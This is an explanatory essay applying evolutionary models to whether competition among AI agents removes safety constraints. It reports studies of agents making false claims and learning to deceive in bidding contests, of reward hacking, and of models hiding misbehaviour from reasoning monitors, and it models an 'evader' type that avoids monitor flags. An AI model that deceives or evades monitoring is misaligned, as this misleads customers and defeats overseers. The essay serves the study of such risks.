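# Does competition select against safety constraints in populations of AI agents?

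## What it means for safety to be a losing trait

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers limit what these agents may do, and researchers disagree about whether those limits can last once agents compete. Suppose a company uses two agents to sell software subscriptions by chat. They are identical except that one is instructed never to exaggerate what the product can do. At the end of each month, the company deletes the agent that sold less and runs two copies of the other.

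The instruction is a *safety constraint*, a limit on what an agent will do to succeed. Rules against causing harm or skipping a safety check are also safety constraints. An agent that observes a given constraint is *constrained* with respect to it, and one that does not is *unconstrained*, even if it observes others. A constraint's *competitive cost* is the success an agent gives up, relative to rivals, by observing it. If the honest seller closes 8 of every 100 conversations and its rival closes 10, the competitive cost is two sales per 100 conversations. Researchers who measure the cost as lost capability, such as a lower test score, call it a safety tax or alignment tax.

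An agent's *fitness* is the number of copies it can expect to leave in the next round. It depends on how the operator decides which agents to copy, as well as on the cost in lost sales. If each seller has 100 conversations a month, the honest one still comes out ahead by luck about 31 percent of the time (splitting ties evenly), so its fitness is 0.62 and its rival's is 1.38. With 1,000 conversations each, it comes out ahead only about 6 percent of the time, and its fitness drops to 0.12, even though the cost per conversation is the same. *Selection* is the change in a population's make-up that results when someone copies or keeps some variants more than others.

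Competition alone does not select against safety. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competitive pressure can exist where no adaptation is possible. If a company ran one honest and one dishonest sales agent forever and never copied either, the honest one would lose sales every month but still make up half the population.

The same survey distinguishes an agent's capabilities from its *dispositions*, character traits that are largely independent of the goal it has been given. Two agents told to sell subscriptions, for example, can differ in how honestly they do it. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution selected for dishonesty, aggression and spite in humans, and that competitive training could select for the same traits in AI agents. They point to two settings in particular, one in which developers select systems by their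 performance relative to others, and one in which developers give systems opposed objectives, such as control of a limited resource. The two-seller shop is an example of the first. When it appeared, the survey listed as largely unanswered the question of whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

### Variation, heredity and differential copying

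Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, so parents with many descendants tend to have offspring who also leave many. Lewontin remarked that the inheritance could be cultural rather than genetic. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. A population of two bacterial strains in a surplus of broth will evolve if one strain divides faster than the other. Similarly, selection can act against honest sellers without the operator deleting any of them. If demand for sellers doubles every month and the operator meets it mostly with copies of the exaggerator, the number of honest sellers can grow while their share of the population falls.

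AI agents can vary in their weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), their prompts (the standing instructions an agent reads before each job) or the memories they carry from one job to the next, and a safety constraint may be in any of these. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add to this list tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers attach to a model). New variants arise when someone, or the agent itself, rewrites a prompt, trains a model further or merges two models.

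Heredity is exact when an operator copies a file, and looser when another model rewrites the parent's prompt. By 1985, in a passage that *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, Lewontin required heritable traits rather than heritable fitness. The difference matters a little here because a copy can inherit a trait without the advantage it gave the parent. For example, if an operator copies the exaggerating seller into a market where customers check every claim, the copy will still exaggerate but will no longer benefit from it.

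For now, differential copying mostly results from people's decisions, such as when a developer retires a model, a customer switches supplier, or a regulator bans a product. Engineers can also automate it. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents earn wealth by contributing to successful work. To get a better team, the system deletes any agent whose wealth falls below zero and makes new agents by altering wealthy ones. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users decide instead. Each user compares results with a random peer and may copy that peer's choice of model and general attitude in prompting, with larger payoff gaps making copying more likely. The mix of agents in use shifts even though no agent goes bankrupt.

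### Choice, learning and replacement

Suppose that after a year all the company's sellers exaggerate. The honest seller may have dropped its rule whenever it was about to lose a sale, or gradually learned to ignore the rule, or followed the rule until the operator deleted the seller. These cases look alike from outside, but a fix for one does little for the others.

*Choice* is a decision to drop a constraint in a particular situation, without any change to the agent itself. The constraint returns when the pressure is removed, so a test for choice runs the same agent with and without pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) reports that language-model agents gave up safety to reach a goal when no compliant way remained. Models with stronger reasoning did so faster and constructed justifications for it. The pressure came from the task rather than from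 rivals, though a rival could create the same situation by taking every sale that an honest pitch might have won. The paper also explores a remedy called pressure isolation, which separates the agent's decisions from the signals of pressure. For the seller, that might mean never showing it the sales table.

*Learning* is a lasting change to one agent, through an update to its weights or an edit to its prompt or memory. Evidence for it has to compare the same agent before and after. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to the two-seller shop. Two agents, each with a private record of what it can deliver, bid for a contract, and a client (also a language model) picks a winner on their public statements alone. Before any learning, in one-shot bids with no instruction for or against deception, each of the six models made at least one false claim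 in 84 to 94 percent of sessions. If those models had a constraint against lying, they set it aside by choice. In the learning stage, each agent reviewed a session, drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions once. Among agents with permission to deceive, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent, and it made false claims more often.

Hiding the sales table would not undo the changes an agent has already made to its rules. The operator has to change what the agent learns from, or put the rule where the agent cannot edit it. Hammond and colleagues favour working on the training environment, because they think agents are more likely to develop cooperative tendencies where cooperation is rewarded.

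*Replacement* can change a population without changing any agent in it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studies this process almost in isolation. Twenty agents, running on one model and differing only in their prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Agents that ran out of money were replaced by agents with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts. No agent had a memory or was given its results or the market's payment rules, so none could scheme or learn. In a market that charged for each token of output (a word or a fragment of one) and did not penalise mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Accuracy is a skill rather than a safety constraint, but the same mechanism would act on a safety constraint that reduced profit.

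A constraint's disappearance is weak evidence by itself that competition selected against it. In the two-seller shop, a constraint that put its seller at no disadvantage would still vanish in the first month half the time, because the operator always deletes one seller. Researchers therefore want a *neutral control*, a run with copying and variation but no reward for success. Pilgrim and colleagues ran one by removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, a change they could not distinguish statistically from chance, whereas it collapsed in the market that charged for tokens. This makes it hard to attribute the collapse to the way the prompts varied.

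Retraining the honest seller would be pointless, since nothing is wrong with it. The remedy has to act on the rule for copying, and somebody has to track the rule's effects. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, including records of prompts, memory states, adapters and merged models. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists "safety variant elimination" among the threats that an attacker could provoke, and warns that standard tests of individual agents cannot reveal it. That warning seems too strong as a general statement. It holds for a test that the operator runs once, before launch, because the honest seller would pass then and continue to pass until its deletion. But an operator who tested every agent on the current roster each month would see the honest share falling.

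Training methods can combine these routes. Self-play, which trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, works by learning. Population-based training combines learning and replacement by training many agents in parallel while replacing weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. *Price's equation made clear* explains an accounting identity that biologists use for such mixtures. It splits the change in a population's average trait into one part due to selection and another due to systematic differences between parents and offspring. Replacement can also involve choice. A seller that is honest until it is about to lose a sale may outsell one that is always honest, and if the operator copies it, a tendency to choose badly under pressure spreads.

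### Cooperation and reward hacking

Evidence about cooperation is not necessarily evidence about safety constraints. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90 percent among Claude agents and declined from about 70 percent among GPT-4 agents. These figures measure how the agents treated one another, which may differ from how they treat anyone else. Two sellers could cooperate by agreeing to keep prices high, and their customers would pay more. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion and class it as a failure. Conversely, an agent that never lies may still compete ruthlessly.

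The other related problem is reward hacking, in which an agent earns the reward its designers specified without performing the task they intended. A seller on commission could do this by signing up customers who do not exist, even with no rivals and no copying. Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish their result from reward hacking because they told the agents nothing about payment and gave them no feedback, so no individual agent was exploiting a specification. The two are still similar, because in both cases somebody is rewarding a number that only partly tracks what they want.

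### What "safety loses" assumes

The claim that selection will remove a safety constraint depends on four premises beyond Lewontin's: the constraint puts agents at a disadvantage, the disadvantage makes them less likely to be copied, nothing offsets it, and nobody keeps restoring the constraint. If any of these is false, the argument fails, although the constraint may still disappear by chance, or because agents choose or learn to drop it.

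Whether a constraint puts an agent at a disadvantage has to be measured. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better because they have more options, but extra options help only an agent that uses them well. In Ying and colleagues' longer bidding contests, where agents could cross-examine each other, explicit permission to deceive raised the number of false claims in all seven pairings of models. It lowered the win rate in six pairings and left it unchanged in the seventh. The agents without this permission were not honest either, so the comparison does not measure how honesty affects an agent's success, but it does show that loosening a constraint can lose an agent business.

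For safety to be a losing trait, the sales it loses must also affect which agents the operator copies. If the operator renews agents based on customer complaints, sales no longer determine which agents are copied, and agents that sell more may even be copied less. Judging agents on 100 noisy conversations weakens the link between sales and copying.

Much of the practical difficulty lies in offsets. Refunds, lawsuits and lost repeat custom may all fall on the exaggerating seller and leave the honest one ahead over a year. But they protect the honest seller only if the operator can see them before choosing which agent to keep. A refund in June comes too late to save an agent that the operator deleted in March. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) makes the related point that people who deliberately breed AI systems will have to judge complex ones by their outward behaviour,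 which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. If a constraint's only benefit is to prevent one disaster in ten years, breeders would see its drawbacks every month but would almost never see that benefit.

Restoring the constraint can stop selection from removing it. If the operator pastes the rule against exaggeration into every new copy and the agents keep following it, every seller stays honest however badly honesty sells, because selection has no variation to act on. A company that controls all its own agents can do this easily, but it is harder where agents rewrite their own prompts. The company itself also then gives up two sales in every hundred conversations while competing with other companies that may not have the rule.

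## How selection removes a costly constraint

A model with two types of agent is enough to show how fast a constraint disappears and how much effort it takes to keep it. The model leaves out chance, links between traits and agents' effects on one another, so later parts of this section add them.

### The two-type model

Take a large population of sales agents that differ only in whether they observe a rule against exaggeration. Each generation, the operator replaces all of them with exact copies. For every copy that an unconstrained agent leaves, a constrained agent leaves 1 − k. If x is the constrained share, average fitness is x(1 − k) + (1 − x), or 1 − kx, and the constrained share in the next generation is

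x′ = x(1 − k) / (1 − kx).

The ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents is easier to track because average fitness cancels out. The ratio shrinks by the same factor, 1 − k, every generation, so after t generations it is (1 − k)^t times its starting value.

Suppose that 90 percent of the agents are constrained at the start and k is 0.05. The ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents starts at 9 and falls to 1 (parity) after ln 9 / −ln 0.95, or about 43 generations. The constrained share reaches 1 percent, a ratio of 1 to 99, after about 133 generations. The share drops by only half a percentage point in the first generation, compared with 1.3 points per generation around parity. Parity takes three and a half years with monthly copying and less than two days with hourly copying. Hendrycks likewise argues that the number of generations matters more than the time that passes.

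In this model, k measures the loss of copies, which can differ a lot from the loss of sales. In the two-seller shop, the honest seller made 8 sales for every 10 its rival made. If the operator had copied sellers in proportion to their sales, k would have been 0.2. Under the shop's actual rule, k was about 0.55, or about 0.94 with 1,000 conversations a month.

Whether selection removes a constraint depends only on the fitness of constrained agents relative to unconstrained ones. A benefit that raises both types' fitness by the same factor leaves that ratio unchanged, so it does not protect the constraint. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with some AI systems that serve humans and replicate less as a result. Their service may make humans better able to support AI, but if all AI lineages receive that support equally, the ones that contributed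 nothing gain just as much.

The population can become unsafe without any agent becoming less safe. Suppose constrained sellers mislead 1 customer in 1,000 by accident, unconstrained sellers mislead 20 in 1,000, and the company tolerates an average of 10. Although each seller misleads customers at the same rate as its ancestors, the average rises from 2.9 at the start to above 10 in generation 41, when the constrained share drops below 53 percent.

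### Restoration and detection

Suppose that after each round of copying, the operator finds a fraction r of the unconstrained agents and restores the rule in them. Selection multiplies the unconstrained share by 1 / (1 − kx), and restoration multiplies it by 1 − r. These effects cancel when kx = r, so the constrained share x settles at r/k. If k is 0.05 and r is 0.02, it settles at 40 percent, whether it started at 90 percent or 10 percent. If r is at least k, the constrained share rises to 100 percent.

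Even weak restoration preserves some constrained agents. As unconstrained agents become common, they compete mostly with each other and their advantage over the average shrinks, while the operator keeps restoring the constraint in the same fraction of them.

The 100 percent figure assumes that copying never loses the rule. If another model rewrites each prompt and drops the rule from a fraction m of constrained agents, the population keeps some unconstrained agents however low k is. At k = 0 the constrained share settles at about r/(r + m), which is two-thirds if r is 0.02 and m is 0.01. Biologists more often study cases in which selection improves a trait and imperfect transmission degrades it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats this balance. Here selection degrades the trait, and the operator improves it between parent and copy.

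Detection instead lowers the fitness of unconstrained agents. If the operator deletes each unconstrained agent with probability d before it can copy itself, unconstrained fitness falls to 1 − d, and the ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents changes by a factor of (1 − k)/(1 − d) per generation. The constraint spreads when d exceeds k. If k is 0.05 and d is 0.08, a population that starts 10 percent constrained becomes half constrained in about 69 generations.

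If fewer than a fraction k of unconstrained agents are caught each generation, deleting them is worse in the long run than restoring their constraint. With k at 0.05, restoring the constraint in 4 percent of unconstrained agents per generation holds the constrained share at 80 percent. Deleting 4 percent only delays the loss. A population that starts at 90 percent constrained falls to 50 percent after about 210 generations, compared with 43 without deletion, and the share keeps falling towards zero.

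False alarms raise the bar. If the operator also deletes a fraction f of constrained agents by mistake, d has to exceed roughly k + f. Harsher penalties do not solve this, because they also increase the reward for evading the monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 20 percent of unconstrained agents and 4 percent of constrained ones, and a third type of agent ignores the rule but gives up 7 percent of its fitness to avoid all flags. With k at 0.05, the fittest type depends on how many flagged agents the operator deletes:

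| Flagged agents deleted | Constrained | Unconstrained | Evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 0.94 | **0.96** | 0.93 |
| Two in five | **0.935** | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.80 | **0.93** |

Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion in their model, where genuine compliance wins only when penalties are in a middle range. They connect it to an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which strong pressure against misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning led the models to hide it. Those models changed through learning rather than being replaced, but the incentive is the same.

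So far k and d have been constant across generations. Real penalties may come in bursts, such as a scandal that gets many unconstrained agents withdrawn at once. The outcome then depends on the product of the ratio's changes over many generations. If a scandal comes once every 20 generations and k is 0.05, it has to remove at least 64 percent of unconstrained agents to undo the constrained agents' losses in between.

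*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an extreme version. All copies of an agent face the same situation in a given generation, and only those that take the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 percent. A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the rule is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 percent of its copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule, even though a copy that chooses at random with those probabilities succeeds only 68 percent of the time. As the paper acknowledges, the result depends on the assumption that copies taking the unrewarded action leave no offspring. It also supports occasional compliance rather than a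 firm constraint. In a test environment that rewards only the task, the lineage that always pursues the task grows fastest.

Lo and Zhao use the same mechanism to explain how alignment might last even when it puts agents at a competitive disadvantage. Agents that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and after such a failure people may preferentially revive the ones that had been useful to them. Alignment then protects a lineage from being lost permanently. It gives no such protection if people cannot tell which systems helped them, or if AI systems become able to revive themselves.

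### The Price equation

If the constrained share falls from 90 to 85 percent, unconstrained sellers may have left more copies, or a model may have dropped the rule while rewriting prompts. The Price equation separates these contributions:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is any measurable property of an agent. If z is 1 for constrained agents and 0 for the rest, its average z̄ is the constrained share, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one generation. An agent's fitness is w, and the population's average fitness is w̄. The selection term, Cov(w, z), measures how strongly fitness and the trait are associated among the parents, and it is negative when constrained agents leave fewer copies than the rest. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its descendants, and E(w Δz) averages these differences over all parents, giving more weight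 to those with more descendants. This term includes the effect of anything that changes the trait between parent and copy.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let q be the share of parents of a given type, and q′ the share of descendants that come from parents of that type, *whatever the descendants themselves are like*. The new average is the sum of q′z′ over all parent types, where z′ is the average trait among a type's descendants. Subtracting the old average, the sum of qz, and rearranging gives

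Δz̄ = Σ(Δq)z + Σq′(Δz).

The first sum is the change that would have occurred if every copy had kept its parent's trait. Replacing q′ with qw/w̄ gives the version with the covariance.

In the two-type model with restoration, the selection term is −kx(1 − x) and the copying term is r(1 − x). Their sum is (1 − x)(r − kx), which is zero when x = r/k. At that point the share of constrained agents stays constant because the operator replaces them as fast as selection removes them in each generation.

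With lineage records, the operator can do the same calculation on real data. Suppose 88 of this month's 100 sellers are copies of constrained sellers and 12 are copies of unconstrained ones, and 3 of the 88 lost the rule when a model rewrote their prompts. The constrained share has then fallen from 90% to 85%. Selection accounts for 2 points of that fall and copying for the other 3. Changing how the company picks sellers to copy would not prevent the loss from copying.

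Of the three ways to lose a constraint, replacement falls under the selection term. Learning falls under the copying term if an agent that survives the month counts as its own descendant, but that term also includes copying errors and deliberate restoration, and the equation does not separate the three. Choice may not appear in the equation at all. A seller that breaks its rule under pressure still has the rule in its prompt, so an operator who defines z by reading prompts will miss the violation.

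The selection term measures only an association between the trait and fitness. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a third factor could be responsible for both. For example, honest sellers might leave fewer copies because they happen to run on an older model. Luck alone can also produce a nonzero covariance in a small population, so a neutral control is still necessary.

Some critics reject the equation. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology", which he had used first, but replies that much of mathematics consists of finding useful ways to rewrite the same quantity. He also agrees that the equation cannot follow a population over many generations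 without added assumptions about future fitness. It is still useful for working out why a share fell last month. Hendrycks notes that the equation does not refer to genes, and takes this as support for applying Darwinian reasoning to AI. The equation does apply to AI, but because it holds for any population, we need evidence about the sign of the covariance to show that selection will act against safety.

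### Correlated traits

A constraint can disappear even if it has no effect on fitness, because it is linked to something that does. Breeders have long had a formula for the simple case of one trait. The change from one generation to the next, R, equals heritability times the selection differential, R = h²S, where S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, extended this to several traits at once:

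Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here Δz̄ lists the change in each trait, β lists the direct effect of each trait on relative fitness with the other traits held fixed, and G is a table of the heritable variances and covariances. For two traits, the second changes by G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂, so selection on the first trait moves the second whenever the covariance G₁₂ is not zero.

Suppose persistent sellers sell more, and prompts that make sellers persistent also tend to make them less candid. Let β be 0.3 for persistence and 0.1 for candour, the heritable variance of candour be 0.5, and the covariance between the two traits be −0.2. Candour then changes by (0.3 × −0.2) + (0.1 × 0.5) = −0.01, so it declines even though customers reward it directly. Accuracy may have fallen in a similar way in Pilgrim and colleagues' token-price market, through its link with longer and costlier answers.

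One of Lande and Arnold's examples has this pattern. After a storm, Arnold collected 94 bugs on the shore of Lake Michigan, of which 39 were alive. With other measurements held fixed, a larger thorax improved a bug's chances of survival, with a standardised effect of 0.58. But the survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the bugs that died, because bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings, which were a serious disadvantage, with an effect of −0.74 (Holsinger, 2017, *Selection on multiple characters*). These figures describe selection within one generation. Lande and Arnold treated inheritance as a separate process, since survivors pass on only the heritable part of their traits (Svensson, 2023, *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*).

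Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, applies the idea to alignment tests. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value to the world. Only test performance affects copying. A belief is deceptive if it scores well and does harm. When test score and true value were uncorrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from about 25 percent to about 35 percent, and average true value stayed close to zero. When they were perfectly correlated, deceptive beliefs disappeared and average true value rose to about 0.4. The models' final test scores were nearly the same in both cases, so an evaluator could not have used them to tell which population had the higher true value. Stronger selection mostly brought the same outcome sooner. The simulation used no language models, and Eicher chose the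 correlations, so it illustrates a mechanism but does not show how common it is.

Predictions from Gβ assume that G stays constant. Holsinger lists this among the caveats to using the formula for long-term evolution in animals, and the assumption is more doubtful for AI agents because a new base model or prompt template can suddenly change every covariance. This also gives operators a remedy that animal breeders mostly lack. If persistence and candour are linked only because someone wrote them into the same prompt, an operator can write a new prompt that separates them.

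### Frequency dependence and evolutionary stability

In the two-type model, a constraint lowers an agent's fitness by the same amount however many other agents are constrained. Often the effect will depend on which other agents are present. Evolutionary game theory studies this frequency-dependent selection, usually by modeling it as a game whose payoffs represent fitness. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the field in 1973 to explain animal contests. Han (2023) describes it in *Evolutionary game theory* and applies it to developers racing to build AI.

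Suppose agents work on contracts in random pairs. Two constrained agents can rely on each other's reports, and each earns 5. A constrained agent that relies on an unconstrained partner's false report earns nothing. An unconstrained agent rechecks everything and earns 3 with any partner.

| | Partner is constrained | Partner is unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained agent earns | 5 | 0 |
| Unconstrained agent earns | 3 | 3 |

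If a share x of the population is constrained, a constrained agent earns 5x on average. That is more than an unconstrained agent's 3 when x is above 0.6. A population that starts above 60 percent constrained therefore moves to 100 percent, and one that starts below 60 percent moves to zero.

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small enough group of agents with any other strategy does worse and dies out. Both strategies in this game are stable. A few unconstrained agents among constrained ones earn 3 while the constrained agents earn nearly 5, and a few constrained agents among unconstrained ones earn almost nothing. The constraint can therefore last in this game without restoration or detection if it starts out common.

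Small changes to the payoffs alter this. If an unconstrained agent could cheat a constrained partner and earn 6, it would do better in any population and the constraint would always disappear, as in the two-type model. A mixture can also be stable, for example if exaggeration helps sellers while buyers trust them but stops helping once exaggerators are common and buyers discount every claim. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, classify two-strategy games into dominance, coexistence, two stable endpoints, and neutrality.

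When both endpoints are stable, the one with the *risk-dominant* strategy is harder to leave. A strategy is risk-dominant if it does better than the other against an even mixture of the two. Against such a mixture, constrained agents in the contract game average 2.5 and unconstrained agents 3, so being unconstrained is risk-dominant, even though a fully constrained population earns more per agent. Random changes would have to convert 40 percent of a constrained population before selection converted the rest. The reverse shift would require them to convert 60 percent of an unconstrained population.

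Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether agents could keep one another aligned by refusing to trade with violators. In Chassang's model, farming agents grow hops or barley and have to trade to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in acquiring more farms. Giving leaves less to invest, so agents that simply give lose out to selfish ones. A rule to trade only with givers helps, but it is not evolutionarily stable. Once everyone gives, an agent that stops checking its partners loses nothing, so non-checkers can accumulate and selfish agents can then find partners. Adding a rule to trade only with agents that check doesn't solve this, because agents can stop enforcing the added rule without losing anything. Chassang proves that a recursive rule does work. Under this rule, agents refuse to trade with any partner that has weakened any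 part of the rule, including this part, so a rare deviant has almost nobody to trade with.

### Population size and chance

Evolutionary stability is defined for very large populations and small, one-off disturbances. But a company might run five agents, and luck matters a great deal in a group that small. The standard model for small populations is the Moran process. At each step, one agent leaves a copy, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. Without new mutations, one type eventually takes over the whole population. The *fixation probability* is the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over.

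Traulsen and Hauert derive it by comparing how likely the number of mutants is to go down by one with how likely it is to go up by one. For a single unconstrained agent among constrained ones, that ratio is always 1 − k. With N agents, the fixation probability is 1 divided by the sum 1 + (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + … + (1 − k)^(N−1), which simplifies to

k / (1 − (1 − k)^N).

When k = 0, every term in the sum is 1, so the probability is 1/N, the value for chance alone. The results for k = 0.05 are as follows.

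| Probability of taking over | 5 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One unconstrained agent among constrained ones | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| One constrained agent among unconstrained ones | 0.18 | 0.0003 |
| One agent by chance alone | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Among five agents, selection hardly matters, so a takeover by the unconstrained type is very weak evidence about whether the constraint was costly. Compared with chance, an unconstrained mutant among 100 agents is five times as likely to take over, and a constrained mutant is about 30 times less likely. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, a group of five will be fully constrained about 45 percent of the time in the long run, compared with about 0.6 percent for a group of 100.

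Most unconstrained mutants fail even in large populations. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) gives the large-population limit of a mutant's chance of taking over, which for these numbers is k, or 1 in 20. The other 19 disappear by chance, so an operator learns little from seeing one disappear. On average, it takes about 20 mutants for one to take over, and larger populations produce mutants more often.

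In games with two stable endpoints, selection works against a mutant until its share of the population passes a tipping point. Traulsen and Hauert give a rule for large populations under weak selection, where payoffs affect fitness only slightly: a mutant strategy has a better than 1/N chance of taking over, the chance for a neutral mutant, only if its tipping point is below one-third of the population. In the contract game, the tipping point is 40 percent for unconstrained mutants and 60 percent for constrained ones. Both types are therefore less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and the constrained type is the less likely of the two.

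Chassang applies this kind of analysis to the recursive enforcers and finds that they do not remain stable under repeated mutation. Enforcers refuse to trade with selfish agents, so each type trades only with its own kind, but enforcers also give away part of what they make. If they give away half, selfish agents win once they exceed a third of the population. With ten agents, a selfish mutant takes over an enforcer population with probability 0.026, while an enforcer takes over a selfish population with probability 0.00005. If mutation is rare and symmetric, the population consists of enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time. Chassang considers even the assumption of symmetric mutation optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a written principle than to rediscover it.

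These long-run shares don't show how long the population would take to reach them. By the same formulas, a single selfish mutant among 100 enforcers would take over less than once in 10^17 attempts, so if mutants really arrived one at a time, the enforcers would last longer than any company running them.

Each run of Chassang's simulation with language-model agents began with 100 farms, each governed by a short written constitution, and lasted 100 rounds. There were ten runs per starting constitution. Over the whole simulation, humans received 14 percent of the beer from farms that began as simple givers, 22 percent from those that also refused to trade with non-givers, and 27 percent from those with the recursive rule. By the last 20 rounds, humans' share had fallen to around 6 percent in all three cases. The recursive rule blocked so much trade that humans got hardly any more beer in total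 than under the simpler refusal rule.

The simulation was far from the rare-mutation case. To save time and money, Chassang replaced 40 percent of farms every round and gave each farm a 25 percent chance of having a principle rewritten. Every farm also revised its whole constitution each round based on its results, so we can't tell from the overall decline how much was due to learning and how much to replacement. The Price equation could separate the two effects, given records of which farm each constitution came from.

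Chassang's proposed fix is a "pragmatic" enforcer, which gives to humans and shuns violators only while its own type is a sufficiently large majority. When outnumbered, it keeps all its beer and trades with anyone, which avoids the disadvantage of following a rule it cannot enforce. With suitable thresholds, this type remains dominant in the model even under repeated mutation, and in the simulation it kept alignment higher for longer than the other constitutions did. But humans get nothing from these agents whenever selfish ones are common. A rule against lying or causing harm would be much less useful if it lapsed under the same conditions.

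## When a constraint helps the agent that has it

An unconstrained agent can do everything a constrained one can, plus whatever the constraint forbids. If it always picks its best option, it seems it could never do worse.

A constraint cannot help a single agent in a fixed environment. Suppose a coding agent has to pass as many of 100 tests as possible, and a constraint forbids it to edit the tests. Removing the constraint gives the agent more options, which cannot lower the highest score available to it. The argument assumes that the agent finds its best option, which Ying and colleagues' bidders with permission to deceive evidently did not. It also assumes that an option's value doesn't depend on what else the agent could have done. This second assumption often fails in games, because other players act on what they expect the agent to do.

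### Commitment

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considers a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this, so has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Suppose the seller would accept anything over $15,000, and without the bet the two would have settled at $18,000, leaving the buyer $2,000 better off. With the bet, paying $18,000 would leave the buyer $3,000 worse off than not buying, so the buyer would walk away. The seller's best choice is now to accept $16,000, which doubles the buyer's gain to $4,000.

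The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can cancel it. As Schelling points out, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. And if the seller has already made a similar bet that he won't sell below $19,000, there is no sale and both are worse off.

The buyer gains here at the seller's expense. A safety constraint is usually closer to what Schelling calls a promise, which reassures the other party. One of his examples is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. It is a burden once somebody sues, but without it few people would lend the corporation money. Similarly, suppose a client is deciding whether to give an agent access to its customer records:

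| | Client earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Client declines | 0 | 0 |
| Client hires, agent keeps the records private | 4 | 3 |
| Client hires, agent sells the records | −5 | 5 |

Once hired, an unconstrained agent does better by selling the records. The client expects this and doesn't hire the agent, so the agent earns nothing. If the client can verify that a constraint stops the agent from selling records, the client hires the agent, which earns 3.

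A constraint can also make an agent a poor target for pressure. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying the driver does not control the lock, which gives a robber less reason to threaten the driver. Users likewise have little reason to spend hours trying to talk a support agent into a large refund if they know it cannot issue one.

An unconstrained agent that can bind itself whenever a constraint would help it would do at least as well as a permanently constrained one, but it is constrained for as long as each commitment lasts. Selection may therefore favour constraints that an agent can adopt for one client and drop for the next.

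### Visibility

Suppose clients cannot tell constrained agents from unconstrained ones. If a share q of agents is constrained, hiring an agent at random earns a client 4q − 5(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 5/9. While clients keep hiring, unconstrained agents earn 5 and constrained agents earn 3, so selection reduces the constrained share until hiring stops.

Suppose that a test exposes unconstrained agents with probability d and never fails a constrained one. If clients hire every agent that passes, unconstrained agents earn 5(1 − d) on average, which is less than the 3 that constrained agents earn when d is above 0.4. A test that catches half of the unconstrained agents is therefore accurate enough to give constrained agents the advantage. But with d at 0.5, clients are willing to hire the agents that pass only if more than about 38 percent of all agents are constrained.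 Below that share, no agents are hired and the constraint has no advantage.

Economists have studied the general problem with models in which preferences evolve and actual payoffs determine fitness. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, show that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning it wastes none of the available payoff. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the hiring game, the client declines in that equilibrium. Alger and Weibull (2018) review this literature in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and conclude that evolution favours pure material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. A marketplace where clients hire anonymous agents at random would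 meet both conditions.

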